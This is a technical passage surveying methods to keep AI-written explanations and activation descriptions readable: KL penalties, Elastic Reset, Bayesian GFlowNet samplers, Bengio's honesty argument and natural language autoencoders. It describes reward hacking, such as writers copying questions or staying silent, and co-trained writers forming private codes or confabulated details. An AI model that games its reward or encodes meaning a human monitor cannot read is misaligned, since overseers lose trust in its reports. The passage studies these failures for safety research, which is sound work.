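They also found that longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of empty turns as shorter ones, even though their divergence per token was lower, so they recommend counting total divergence. By that standard, the explanation with 0.05 nats per token over 150 tokens has a divergence of 7.5 nats, three quarters of the smaller budget in this experiment.

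The evidence has limits. The proof covers an imitator that no computer can run, and it shows that a harmful policy exists close to the imitator, not that training would find it. In the experiment, silence was simple for reasons mostly unrelated to its being the best strategy, so Cohen and colleagues did not confirm the part of their argument that links high reward to simplicity. The reward was also crude, and a reader that had to reconstruct something from the teacher's words would have given silence a low score. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model, but this offers little reassurance because repeated silence was such a solution.

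Cohen and colleagues don't recommend abandoning KL divergence. They prove that limiting total variation distance, another common measure of the difference between distributions, would be worse. Under that limit, only actions that maximize the reward would become more probable, even if the reference model were a perfect copy of a trusted person. A KL limit at least rules out any action to which the reference model gives zero probability.

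One proposal is to replace the reference model with a cautious imitator of a person, which would give each word the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis about the person assigns it. If three hypotheses gave "dog" probabilities of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, and "kettle" 0.02, 0.001 and 0, the imitator would use 0.8 for "dog" and 0 for "kettle". The probabilities would add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator would ask a person for help. As long as the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, a writer within a given divergence of this imitator is also within that divergence of the person. No one yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a real language model, and the method needs people who can answer its questions, at least early on.

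### Resetting the writer

A KL penalty acts on every training step. Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, instead let the writer drift for a while and then move it back. Their method keeps a running average of the writer's parameters during training. At fixed intervals, it replaces the writer's parameters with this average and resets the average to the original model's parameters. Training then continues from a writer that has kept some of what it learned from the reward.

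They tested the method on the translation game with a newer type of network than Lee and colleagues used. Training lasted 50,000 steps, with a reset every 23,000 steps. The table shows average BLEU scores over five runs.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Reader only, writer fixed | 36.3 | 30.8 |
| Reward alone | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Reward with KL penalty | 30.8 | 33.2 |
| Reward with human translations | 35.2 | 32.2 |
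| Seeded iterated learning | 27.3 | 28.2 |
| Elastic Reset | 36.3 | 32.9 |

Reward training lowered the writer's English BLEU score by 6.7 points, and the KL penalty recovered only 1.2 of them. The weak result is unsurprising, because the reference model was a small language model trained on English text. It never received the French sentence, so the penalty couldn't distinguish a correct translation from another fluent sentence. The test is imperfect, since BLEU mixes fluency with meaning and a heavier penalty might have done better. Lee and colleagues' language-model reward didn't depend on the French either, but it had restored much more of the English in their version of the game.

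Elastic Reset kept the English score at its original level and scored only 0.3 points lower on German than reward training alone. At the first reset, the English score rose sharply, while the German score dipped but recovered within 5,000 steps. The method also used a KL penalty, but with a coefficient one fiftieth as large. Seeded iterated learning did worse than reward training alone on both scores, despite extensive tuning and correspondence with its developers. This casts some doubt on how well its earlier success carries over to other networks and training methods.

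The advantage was smaller in larger models but still present. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, which has seven billion parameters, to answer technical questions. With standard reward training and a KL penalty, the share of programming problems it solved on the first attempt fell from 11.0 to 7.8 percent. With Elastic Reset and the same penalty, the share stayed at 11.0 percent and the reward was slightly higher. In a separate task of completing film reviews with positive sentiment, Elastic Reset without a KL penalty roughly matched the best results of standard training with one.

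*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) also found that averaging a model's parameters from before and after reward training can work better than a stronger KL penalty. In its tests of several KL coefficients, a larger coefficient only partly reduced the loss of earlier abilities. Averaging gave a much better balance between those abilities and the reward.

Resetting and averaging pull the writer back towards a model that received the input and already had some skill at describing it. In the translation game, the original writer could already translate French, so moving back towards it restored meaning along with grammar. The same procedure would restore much less if the original model had never learned to describe its inputs correctly. The timing of the resets also matters, and Noukhovitch and colleagues chose it by judging when the writer seemed to be overfitting. In the translation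 game, they could score the writer's English against human translations, but that comparison wouldn't be possible for explanations with no human-written references.

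## Language-model priors in Bayesian inference over explanations

Reward training with a KL penalty of one particular strength is equivalent to Bayesian inference. The reference model supplies the prior probability of each explanation, the reader supplies the probability of the outcome given that explanation, and the best writer samples explanations in proportion to the product of the two. The proposal to seek honest explanations through Bayesian inference starts from this result, although later versions use a different prior.

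### Three explanations for a wet street

Suppose a street was dry at midnight (x) and is wet at six in the morning (y). An explanation z describes what happened in between. By Bayes' rule, its posterior probability is

p(z | x, y) = p(z | x) · p(y | x, z) / p(y | x)

The prior p(z | x) is the probability of the explanation before anyone has seen the wet street. When it comes from a language model, it favors fluent explanations. The likelihood p(y | x, z) is the probability of a wet street given the explanation. The divisor adds up the product of prior and likelihood for all possible explanations, so that the posterior probabilities sum to 1.

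The table compares three candidates, on the assumption that every other text has a negligible product.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It rained" | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| "The weather changed" | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| A garbled string | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.95 | 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

A writer trained only to maximize the likelihood would choose the garbled string, while one that samples from the posterior would almost never produce it but would give the vague explanation 43 percent of the time.

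To see the connection with the KL penalty, let the reward be ln p(y | x, z) and set β to 1. The formula for the best writer then gives

q*(z) ∝ p(z | x) · exp(ln p(y | x, z)) = p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

which is the posterior. For other values of β, the likelihood is raised to the power 1/β.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, use this equivalence to explain why the KL penalty works. Without the penalty, the best writer puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward, even if the reward perfectly captures what people want. The penalty gives the writer a whole distribution to match. Training can then fail because the target distribution is wrong or because the writer approximates it badly.

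The equivalence describes the ideal end point of training, which real runs may not reach. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives limited guidance on choosing training settings.

### How to train a model to sample from the posterior

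A language model writes from left to right, but whether a first word is a good choice depends on how well the finished explanation will account for y. Working this out afresh for every case would require an enormous search. Hu and colleagues use amortized inference instead, training a writer once so that it can sample good explanations directly. Their method is a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. The reward here is the product from the table:

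R(z) = p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Training goes as follows:

1. Copy a pretrained language model. The copy becomes the writer, and the original stays fixed and supplies both factors of the reward.
2. Take a question and its answer from the training data, and collect candidate explanations. Some come from the writer, some from a version of it with a different degree of randomness, and some from a store of earlier explanations.
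3. Compute the reward for each candidate and for the shorter texts that would result from stopping earlier.
4. Compare the rewards of these texts with the writer's probabilities for them. If the writer samples correctly, the two sets of numbers have the same ratios.
5. Adjust the writer to reduce the mismatch, and repeat with new candidates.

Suppose "It rained" has a reward of 0.12 and "It rained heavily", which the table left out, has a reward of 0.03. After the words "It rained", a correct writer would stop four times as often as it added "heavily" and then stopped. If the current writer does the first with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.25, the ratio is only 2. The training loss for this pair is the squared logarithm of the mismatch:

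[ln (0.12 · 0.25) / (0.03 · 0.5)]² = (ln 2)² ≈ 0.48

The loss is zero for every pair only when the writer samples in proportion to the reward. The method compares ratios, so it does not need to compute p(y | x), the sum over all possible explanations.

A method that maximized R would always write "It rained", since 0.12 is more than 0.09. The ideal GFlowNet writer gives both fluent explanations, in a ratio of 57 to 43, and the reader's predictions can be averaged over several samples. Penalized reward training with β = 1 has the same target. In practice, though, a GFlowNet can learn from candidates written by anyone, including people, while an ordinary policy gradient relies on the writer's own samples.

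### What the writers produced

Hu and colleagues used GFlowNet training to teach a language model to fill in the missing fourth sentence of five-sentence stories. They trained it on 900 stories and tested it on 100 others. GPT-4 rated the coherence of the completed stories from 1 to 5, giving average scores of 3.4 for the GFlowNet-trained model, 2.7 for a model with supervised training on the same stories, and 2.4 for a prompted model. The original human sentences scored 4.3, though those stories may have been in GPT-4's training data.

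Some of the GFlowNet writer's sentences fit well, such as "He decided to get a dog for his family" in a story about a lonely man who ends up happy. Others were garbled, such as "He looked in a jug and see it was, out." For a story that ends with Jane making a bad impression at her new job, the writer produced "Jane was surprised she did not make a good impression," which makes the ending very likely by stating it but does not explain it.

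The film-review task shows the method's advantage when labels are scarce. The writer completed the phrase "This review is ..." in at most five tokens for the fixed model to read, and the final answer was the majority vote over ten phrases. With 20 labelled reviews, the method reached 81.1 percent accuracy, compared with 69.1 percent for supervised training. With 50, supervised training was slightly more accurate, at 89.7 percent compared with 87.7 percent for the method.

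The phrases were less convincing as explanations. For subjective reviews, the two most common were "about a movie review" and "about the movie experience", each making up about 26 percent of the samples. A person would not conclude from either that a review expresses an opinion, and "about a movie review" also made up 7 percent of the samples for objective reviews. Yet the fixed model had scored only 51.7 percent when asked for the answer directly, so most of the improvement must have come through phrases like these. They were fluent and roughly true, but they affected the model in a way that a human reader would not expect, which is very close to pragmatic drift and happened despite the frozen reader and the fluency prior.

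In a third experiment, the writer solved sums with a calculator that accepted only two numbers at a time. Training used 1,000 questions with answers and 50 worked solutions, all with three or four numbers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. PPO, the comparison method, is a standard way to maximize reward.

| Training | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
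| Supervised | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

The PPO writer often just copied the question. For 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, it wrote "8+7+2+7", which had a log reward of −2.39. The correct step-by-step working had a log reward of −11.72. Language models tend to assign high probability to repetition, so the reward for the useless text was about 11,000 (e^9.33) times as high.

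Hu and colleagues argue that the GFlowNet writer did better with this faulty reward because it is trained to match the whole distribution instead of a single peak. That can be only part of the explanation, because on these figures a perfect sampler would copy the question about 11,000 times for each time it wrote that correct solution. The 50 worked solutions that the researchers added to the store of candidates before training were probably essential, since without them accuracy on sums of three numbers fell from 95.2 to 22.6 percent. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, the target was wrong, and imperfect inference may have helped hide the error.

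These experiments provide little evidence on whether longer explanations would stay readable. The arithmetic writer could produce only numbers and operators, and the classification writer only a few words. Hu and colleagues measured text quality by language-model probability, similarity to human sentences and GPT-4's ratings. They did not test whether people interpreted the explanations the same way the model did.

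Later proposals build on the method. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an early account of the design that Bengio and his collaborators call Scientist AI, includes a similar procedure for finding short explanations. It cautions that researchers had so far tried such inference methods only on narrow-domain theories short enough for small networks to generate. The 2026 version of the design includes the Explainer, an amortized sampler that proposes statements relevant to a question.

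### Three ways back to drift

The prior must keep its full strength for the garbled string's posterior probability to stay near zero. If engineers raise the prior to the power 0.1 to get more informative text and leave the likelihood unchanged, the garbled string's share rises from 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about 13 percent, and the example includes only one of a vast number of garbled strings. Hu and colleagues instead adjusted the prior and the likelihood together. Squaring both changes the split between the two fluent explanations from 57 and 43 percent to 64 and 36, and makes the garbled string even rarer. But when the most likely text is a copied question, the same adjustment favours it even more strongly.

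An imperfect sampler can also introduce drift. A writer that always produces "It rained" has a divergence from the posterior of ln(1/0.57) ≈ 0.56 nats. A writer that follows the posterior 99 percent of the time and produces the garbled string the other 1 percent has a divergence of only about 0.16 nats. The second writer is the better approximation, but a person would prefer to read the first. The first writer, however, misses a plausible explanation altogether. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares the search for good theories to mapping mountains with only an altimeter, because nobody can be sure of having found every peak without visiting every spot.

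The most serious risk comes from updating the language model on the writer's samples, a standard way to improve a model with latent variables. The writer samples explanations from the posterior, and the language model then learns to give those explanations and their outcomes higher probability. Each repetition of these steps replaces the original prior with one learned from the system's own output.

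In the wet-street example, suppose each update fits the samples perfectly and leaves the likelihoods alone. The first posterior becomes the second prior, so the likelihood counts twice. After n updates, the posterior is proportional to

p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)ⁿ⁺¹

where p(z | x) is the original prior. After one update, "It rained" has a posterior probability of 84 percent, which looks like progress. After 46 updates, the garbled string is the most probable text. The effect is the same as lowering β from 1 to 1/47, even though every individual step followed Bayes' rule with the prior at full strength.

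Real training would be messier, because finite samples might never include the garbled string and a model that learns from many cases at once can't fit each one perfectly. But the update usually changes the likelihood too, so the language model becomes a co-trained reader, and words can acquire new meanings without the text becoming less fluent.

Hu and colleagues tried one update of this kind on the film reviews. It raised accuracy from 71.4 to 75.2 percent with 10 labelled reviews, lowered it from 81.1 to 78.7 with 20, and raised it from 87.7 to 89.9 with 50. They did not report how the update affected the wording of the explanations.

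### Explanations that make no difference

An explanation can also remain fluent because the reader ignores it. Miao and Blunsom had this problem when their reader learned to predict each word of a sentence from the words before it. The risk is greater with a pretrained reader that also receives the input, since it may predict the outcome well without the explanation.

Suppose the reader gives the wet street a probability of 0.9 whatever the explanation is. The likelihoods then cancel out of Bayes' rule, and the posterior equals the prior. "The weather changed" is three times as probable as "It rained" only because people would write it more often. The explanation reads well and the prediction may be excellent, but the two are unrelated.

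Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, show that the standard training objective does nothing to prevent this. With our notation, the objective for a given outcome is

ln p(y | x) − D(q(z) ‖ p(z | x, y))

If the reader ignores z, a writer that copies the prior makes the second term zero. If the pretrained model already predicts outcomes as well as possible, the first term can't improve on average either. Ignoring z is therefore an optimal solution, and training starts close to it.

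Altabaa and Lafferty tested a latent variable made of numbers, not text, on tasks that a model can solve by several methods, such as sorting and finding a path through a grid. Under the standard objective, the model's answers came to match the original model's more closely, but the latent variable carried little information about which method the model was using. They then changed the objective to measure what fraction of the original model's prediction error the latent variable removes, and gave extra weight to tokens that were hard for the original model to predict, since those are often where it commits to a method. With these changes, the latent variable came to represent the methods, and the same value could transfer a method from one problem to another.

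The remedy makes the latent variable informative but doesn't give it an ordinary meaning. Altabaa and Lafferty identified the methods by comparing the variable's values with labels they had withheld from training. In a system that writes text, putting more weight on predicting the outcome would have much the same effect as lowering β, and would favour codes as well as good explanations.

### Whether probable text is true

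Even if these technical problems were solved, so that the writer sampled perfectly from a posterior with a fixed fluency prior and the reader used every explanation, the explanations might not be honest. Honesty would require the probabilities to reflect how likely an explanation is to be true, whereas a language model's prior reflects how likely people are to write it.

A language model trained on websites that mostly call a harmless berry poisonous would correctly expect the next website to do the same. If someone eats the berry and is ill the next day, the model might give "The berry was poisonous" a prior of 0.90 and "She had caught a virus" a prior of 0.05. If both explanations make the illness equally likely, the false one ends up 18 times as probable as the true one. The likelihood offers little protection in Hu and colleagues' method, because it comes from the same language model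 and may reflect the same mistake.

A language-model prior also favors platitudes. "The weather changed" is safe to write about almost any night, so its prior was three times as high as that of "It rained". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes the related point that asking a language model to make only true statements is not enough, because people told to state only truths sometimes lie or make mistakes, and the model has learned from what they wrote.

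A fluency prior provides some evidence of truth, since people write many true things and avoid many absurd ones, but it can't distinguish a fact from a popular error.

### The argument for an honest posterior

Bengio and his collaborators accept this criticism of language models. Their reply is to separate the claim that someone wrote a statement from the claim that the statement is true. Bengio and colleagues build their argument for accuracy and honesty on four premises:

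1. The training data contain only true records. A measurement or a proof can stand as a fact, but an ordinary text becomes a record that a particular source made a claim at a particular time.
2. Whenever a source claims something, the system must consider "this claim is true" as one possible cause of the text. Training then favours facts that explain many texts at once over imitation of the texts.
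3. The data and the prior together determine the posterior, and with enough computation the system's answers approach it. The effects that an answer might have on people play no part in training.
4. With enough computation, it becomes vanishingly rare for the system to be highly confident where the posterior is not.

They call an answer honest if it is calibrated and not chosen for its effects. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor. The explanation consists of the statements the Explainer proposed, each with a probability from the Predictor, the part of the system that answers questions.

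The first two premises change the berry example considerably. Suppose the berry has a prior probability of 0.1 of being poisonous, and a website calls it poisonous with probability 0.8 if it is and 0.1 if it isn't. If three independent websites call it poisonous, the probability that it is rises to 98 percent. If all three copied the same source, they count as one, and the probability is only 47 percent. If a laboratory test then finds no toxin, a result with a probability of 0.01 for a poisonous berry and 0.95 for a harmless one, the 47 percent falls to about 1 percent, though the system could still predict correctly that the next website will call the berry poisonous.

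The prior also differs in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, where it depends on the length of a theory's description in bits, not on how often people repeat the theory. A theory whose description is 10 bits longer than another's is 1,024 times less probable under this prior. The system is also meant to compute the probabilities of events rather than sentences, whereas a language model divides its probability between "It rained" and "Rain fell", though both describe the same event.

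This stops explanations from being favored for their popularity, but that alone does not make them useful. Rain is one kind of change in the weather, so "the weather changed" is always at least as probable as "it rained", though it says less. The 2025 design therefore looks for short explanations that reduce uncertainty about the answer. This again rewards usefulness, so something else has to protect the meaning of the words.

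### What ties a hidden statement to its meaning

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Because the variable labelled "the berry is poisonous" is latent, it could come to mean "people believe the berry is poisonous", which would predict the text of websites at least as well. If no one has ever tested the berry, the texts alone might not be enough to distinguish the two meanings.

Bengio and colleagues offer several reasons to expect hidden statements to have their ordinary meaning. Observed and hidden statements use the same language, so the system learns what factual statements mean from measurements and proofs. A sentence's meaning depends on the meanings of its parts, which should help the system extend this understanding to subjects without measurements. Facts also tend to give compact explanations, because a single fact can account for many texts in different contexts.

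The preference for short descriptions supports this reply in some cases. If a theory used "ewe" for rams and "ram" for ewes while the records used the words normally, it would need an extra rule to translate between them, which would make it longer. But this works only where the theory has to connect with such records. If nothing else depends on which of two meanings a hidden variable has, the two versions can be equally short.

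Bengio and colleagues assume that factual explanations have an advantage and that factual language will extend to new subjects, but they acknowledge that both assumptions still need empirical support. The case for them is strongest in subjects with plenty of measurements, such as toxicology, and weaker for people's intentions and beliefs, which the paper classes as unobservable.

Another safeguard is consistency. The Predictor assigns a probability to each statement in an explanation, and training penalizes an explanation whose steps do not support its conclusion. This should expose many bad arguments, but not a consistent change of meaning. If "poisonous" came to mean "widely thought poisonous" in every hidden statement, the probabilities could still be consistent with each other. The Predictor also learns from the hidden statements during training, so it resembles a co-trained reader, but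 it must also account for a large fixed set of records.

Bengio and colleagues specify what converting raw text into records must achieve, but give no algorithm for doing it. They acknowledge that the system might have knowledge it can't express in words, which would then be missing from its explanations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also notes that even with good theories, the most precise answer to a question will often come from a neural network's intuition, which people can't fully interpret.

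The long-term design does not start from a pretrained language model, which avoids one source of trouble. But the 2025 paper proposes adapting an existing model in the short term as a safety check on other systems, and the 2026 paper suggests that experiments with adapted models could provide evidence about the approach. Such experiments could test the second premise directly. Researchers could withhold the measurements on a subject where a popular belief is known to be false, train the system on the remaining records, and compare the probability it assigns to the belief being true with the probability it assigns to people saying it is true.

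## Readability of activation explanations trained by reconstruction

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe activations in words. They are a hard test of readability because no one can write correct descriptions for the model to copy. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an introduction for general readers, describes their use in safety tests of two Claude models before release. The explanations have mostly stayed readable, but the writing has worsened as the reconstructions have improved.

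### From numbers to words and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with three copies of one language model. The target model stays frozen and supplies the activations, while the other two copies become the writer and the reader. For open models, one training step goes as follows:

1. Run a passage through the target model, record the activation h at one token in a middle-to-late layer, and scale it to length 1.
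2. Insert the activation into the writer's prompt, in a place where the numbers for a word would normally go. The prompt asks for four or five snippets of text that describe it.
3. Sample several candidate explanations from the writer.
4. Give each candidate z to the reader, which receives nothing else about the activation and predicts it. Call the prediction ĥ(z).
5. Make the candidates with the smallest squared error, ‖h − ĥ(z)‖², more probable and the others less probable.
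6. Adjust the reader so that its prediction for each candidate moves closer to h.

The writer and reader are updated in parallel. The writer learns by reinforcement learning, while the reader learns by ordinary regression because its correct answer, h, is available. The reader is treated as fixed while it scores a batch of explanations, but it has changed by the next batch, so it is co-trained with the writer.

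The usual progress measure is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

The researchers acknowledge that nothing in this objective requires the text to be readable. A writer could use a hidden code, or copy out the passage that produced the activation so that the reader could recompute the numbers from it. Explanations are limited to about 500 tokens, which is shorter than the passages used in training, so the writer cannot copy a full passage, though some explanations do quote whole sentences.

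### A warm start on summaries

An untrained copy of the target model produces nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it has never received one before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features most useful to a language model for predicting what comes next. The writer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reader learns to predict the activations from the summaries.

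Claude receives the passage but not the activation, so its summary is an informed guess about what the target model represents. The researchers describe the prompt as leading the witness and accept that it introduces unknown biases. After the warm start, FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4. Reward training raises it to 0.6 to 0.8 but takes considerable compute. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

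During reward training, a KL penalty keeps the writer close to a reference model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* specifies that this reference is the writer after its warm start on summaries. The reference also receives the activation, so the penalty measures how far the text departs from what the reference would have written about the same activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit Chalnev with independently developing a closely related design, published in March 2026 as Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles. Chalnev's system also combines a writer, a co-trained reader, a warm start and a KL penalty. Its warm start uses questions about activations and predicting nearby words instead of summaries. The reference model for its KL penalty is the original language model, which was not trained on activations and scores the text without receiving the activation.

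Chalnev's reference model doesn't receive the activation, so it can help keep descriptions fluent but can't help keep them matched to the activation. Anthropic's can favour descriptions that fit the activation, but only to the extent that the warm start taught it which ones do. No one appears to have compared the two penalties on the same model.

### How the writing changed

In early experiments without the warm start, some runs showed structural drift, degenerating into garbled text even though FVE and the reward increased. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the warm start in response, and the garbling did not return in the runs they report. The summaries' style of short paragraphs with bold headings persisted through reward training.

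Writing quality within that style fell steadily, according to both a language model's ratings and the researchers' impression of later checkpoints. The researchers don't find this surprising, because the reward doesn't depend on how well the explanations are written. One explanation concerns a couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it". It makes clear that Claude Opus 4.6 expected to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", which a separate experiment supported. But it also contains the broken phrase "it's what he'd eat it" and a quotation about a white jacket that appears nowhere in the couplet. A person could get the main point, though only by ignoring parts of the explanation.

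As described earlier, paraphrasing, shuffling and translating the explanations caused small losses in FVE. These losses did not grow during training, as they probably would have if the writer had been developing a code that depended on exact wording or order. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of a hidden code, but they think enough optimization pressure would probably produce one eventually.

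Removing contradictions or shortening the text caused the larger losses, and these losses may have grown late in training. The growth could mean only that later explanations contained more information to delete. It also suggests that some contradictory claims were useful to the reader, in which case training would encourage the writer to keep them.

Other researchers' tests of released NLAs, including the one in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, agree with the paraphrase result. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, the reconstruction score of a Qwen NLA survived paraphrasing but collapsed when the content words were masked. The reader therefore relied more on content words than on punctuation or phrasing. However, a faithful paraphrase also preserves names and numbers, and *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* found that replacing these and other specifics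 reduced FVE about three times as much as replacing topics and style.

There is also evidence that private codes can form in this kind of training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* used small models and template-based texts, so the correct content of every activation was known. All five runs of standard training produced wording that was false but useful to the co-trained reader, and most of that usefulness disappeared with a separately trained reader. The models were far smaller than Claude and had been trained on much less English, so the result shows that the objective permits such codes, but not how soon a large NLA would develop them.

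### The effect of a logarithm

A small change to the reward seems to affect the writing. According to the commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the reward is the negative logarithm of the squared error:

r = −ln ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

If the reward were the negative squared error, reducing the error from 0.5 to 0.4 would raise the reward as much as reducing the error from 0.2 to 0.1. With the logarithm, these reductions raise the reward by 0.22 and 0.69, so the writer gains more from improving a reconstruction that is already good.

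Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added the logarithm because a few activations in Gemma-3-27B were much larger than the rest and produced enormous errors. They later began scaling all activations to the same length, so this reason no longer applied. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training was slower and scores on tests involving the target model's written reasoning were slightly lower. But at the same FVE, the scores for writing quality and coherence were substantially higher.

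The researchers don't explain the improvement. The last gains in reconstruction may come from adding details and alternatives that make the text harder to read, and the logarithm gives these gains extra weight. The comparison at equal FVE does show that explanations with the same level of reconstruction can differ in readability.

Better reconstruction does not always make an explanation more useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tracked 12 training runs on the open model Qwen3-8B, using four versions of the method. Every measure of usefulness improved over the first 100 steps. After that, explanations became less helpful for dating extracts from old books and for identifying the method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction kept improving up to step 500. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that helped reconstruction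 more may have displaced information that people would want.

### Separate scores for usefulness, support and writing

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) scored explanations separately for usefulness, writing quality and truth, since an explanation can do well on one and badly on another. They used the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for all the judging, but gave it different information for each task.

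In the utility tests, the model received an explanation and a question but not the source text. It had to identify properties of the source, such as its topic or tense, in 12 classification tasks. It also had to choose the true continuation of the source from ten candidates and predict whether the target model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification.

To assess support, the judge received the explanation and the source text. It divided the explanation into claims and marked each as supported, contradicted or unsupported, quoting the source for the first two. It skipped claims about future text or the target model's hidden computation, which the source can't confirm or refute.

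The judge received only the explanation when assessing the writing. It counted three types of defect: unclear or unfinished wording, contradictions, and needless repetition or filler. It had to support each defect with an exact quotation from the explanation.

In one example, the source gives the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA explanation correctly describes the passage as being about someone's real name, but gives the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The support judge marked these names as contradicted by the source, and the writing judge marked them as incompatible with each other. A squared-error reward might encourage such a list. When the right name is uncertain, the reader minimizes its expected error by predicting an average of the possible activations, and several similar names could help it predict that average better than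 one name would.

Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B with the established method, except that another Qwen model wrote the warm-start explanations. They tested the writers every 100 updates, up to 1,600. FVE reached about 0.75, close to that of Anthropic's released NLAs.

The explanations became more specific. To measure this, the researchers paired similar sources that called for different answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They asked the utility judge who lent the book, giving it first the matching explanation and then the explanation of the other source. The score was

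ln [p(correct answer | matching explanation) / p(correct answer | other explanation)]

The gap between the judge's scores with the matching explanation and with the wrong one rose from 0.6–1.1 nats after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 nats within a few hundred updates. Much of the rise came from the wrong explanation misleading the judge more. The benefit of the matching explanation over no explanation grew from 0.19–0.29 nats to 0.31–0.49 nats. Since the judge was at chance without an explanation, this benefit corresponds to a typical probability for the correct answer of about 60–67 percent at the start and 68–82 percent later.

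Over the same training, more claims lacked support and the writing got worse. Lek and colleagues combined the two changes in an index:

I(t) = ½ · [R(t)/R(0) + D(t)/D(0)]

R is the share of assessed claims that are unsupported or contradicted, D is the number of writing defects per explanation, and time 0 is the end of the warm start. An index of 1 means no overall change. The correlation between the index and FVE was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

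These correlations are high, but two quantities that both rise during training will usually be correlated, whether or not one causes the other. The index also reflects writing more than factual support. Training added 0.71 to 1.00 defects per explanation, bringing the totals in the selected checkpoints to 1.63, 1.38 and 1.50, roughly double the starting counts or more. The share of bad claims started at around two thirds or higher and rose by at most 11 percentage points, a much smaller relative change.

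Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. The difference could come from the target models, the judges or the warm-start texts. In both studies, though, the writing got worse as the explanations became more informative.

### What squared error leaves out

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. When the activation h and the prediction u both have length 1, the squared error is

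‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2 h · u

where h · u measures how closely their directions agree. A given explanation may be compatible with many activations. If μ is the average of those activations, the expected error is 2 − 2 μ · u. The reader does best by pointing u in the direction of μ, which gives

smallest expected error = 2 − 2‖μ‖

The reward therefore depends only on the average of the compatible activations. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with an activation that is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The table compares several explanations by the same formula.

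| Explanation | Directions left | Average | Smallest expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All four | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | Right and left | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Right or up" | Right and up | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.59 |
| "Right" | Right | (1, 0) | 0 |

"Horizontal" and "right or up" both rule out half of the possibilities, but "horizontal" gets no reward because right and left cancel out. The reward can therefore miss useful information, but the example doesn't show how much it misses in practice, because real activations would rarely cancel so exactly.

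By the same arithmetic, a guess does as well on average as an honest partial description, so the reconstruction error does not discourage guessing. Suppose a writer can tell only that the activation is horizontal, but writes "right", and the reader takes the word literally. The error is 0 if the activation points right and 4 if it points left, for an average of 2. Writing "horizontal" also has an expected error of 2.

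### Asking the reader to remove noise

Flow-NLA, the alternative that Lek and colleagues propose, gives the reader a blurred copy of the activation along with the explanation. The reader has to work out what noise was added. In simplified notation, the blurred copy is

x = a · h + b · ε

where ε is random noise and a² + b² = 1. Several activations may be plausible sources of x, and a good explanation helps the reader choose among them.

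Suppose the activation points right, at (1, 0). Lek and colleagues use a noise level of b/a = 0.6 and a blurred copy that, after division by a, lies at (0.55, 0.5), which is almost as close to up as to right. Without an explanation, the probabilities are about 51 percent for right and 44 percent for up, with the rest divided between left and down. The best estimate is about (0.48, 0.41), which has a squared error of 0.44. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up, which raises the probability of right to about 96 percent, moves the best estimate to (0.91, 0), and reduces the squared error to 0.008.

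The writer's reward adds up the reader's errors over many noise levels:

R(h, z) = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂(x, λ, z)‖² dλ, from λ = −8 to λ = 8

Here ε̂ is the reader's estimate of the noise, E is an average over random noise, and λ = ln(a²/b²) is high when the copy is nearly clean. Apart from a term that is the same for every explanation, R is a lower bound on ln p(h | z), the log-probability of the activation given the text. In the four-direction example, "horizontal" scores about ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats higher than an uninformative explanation because it rules out half the possibilities.

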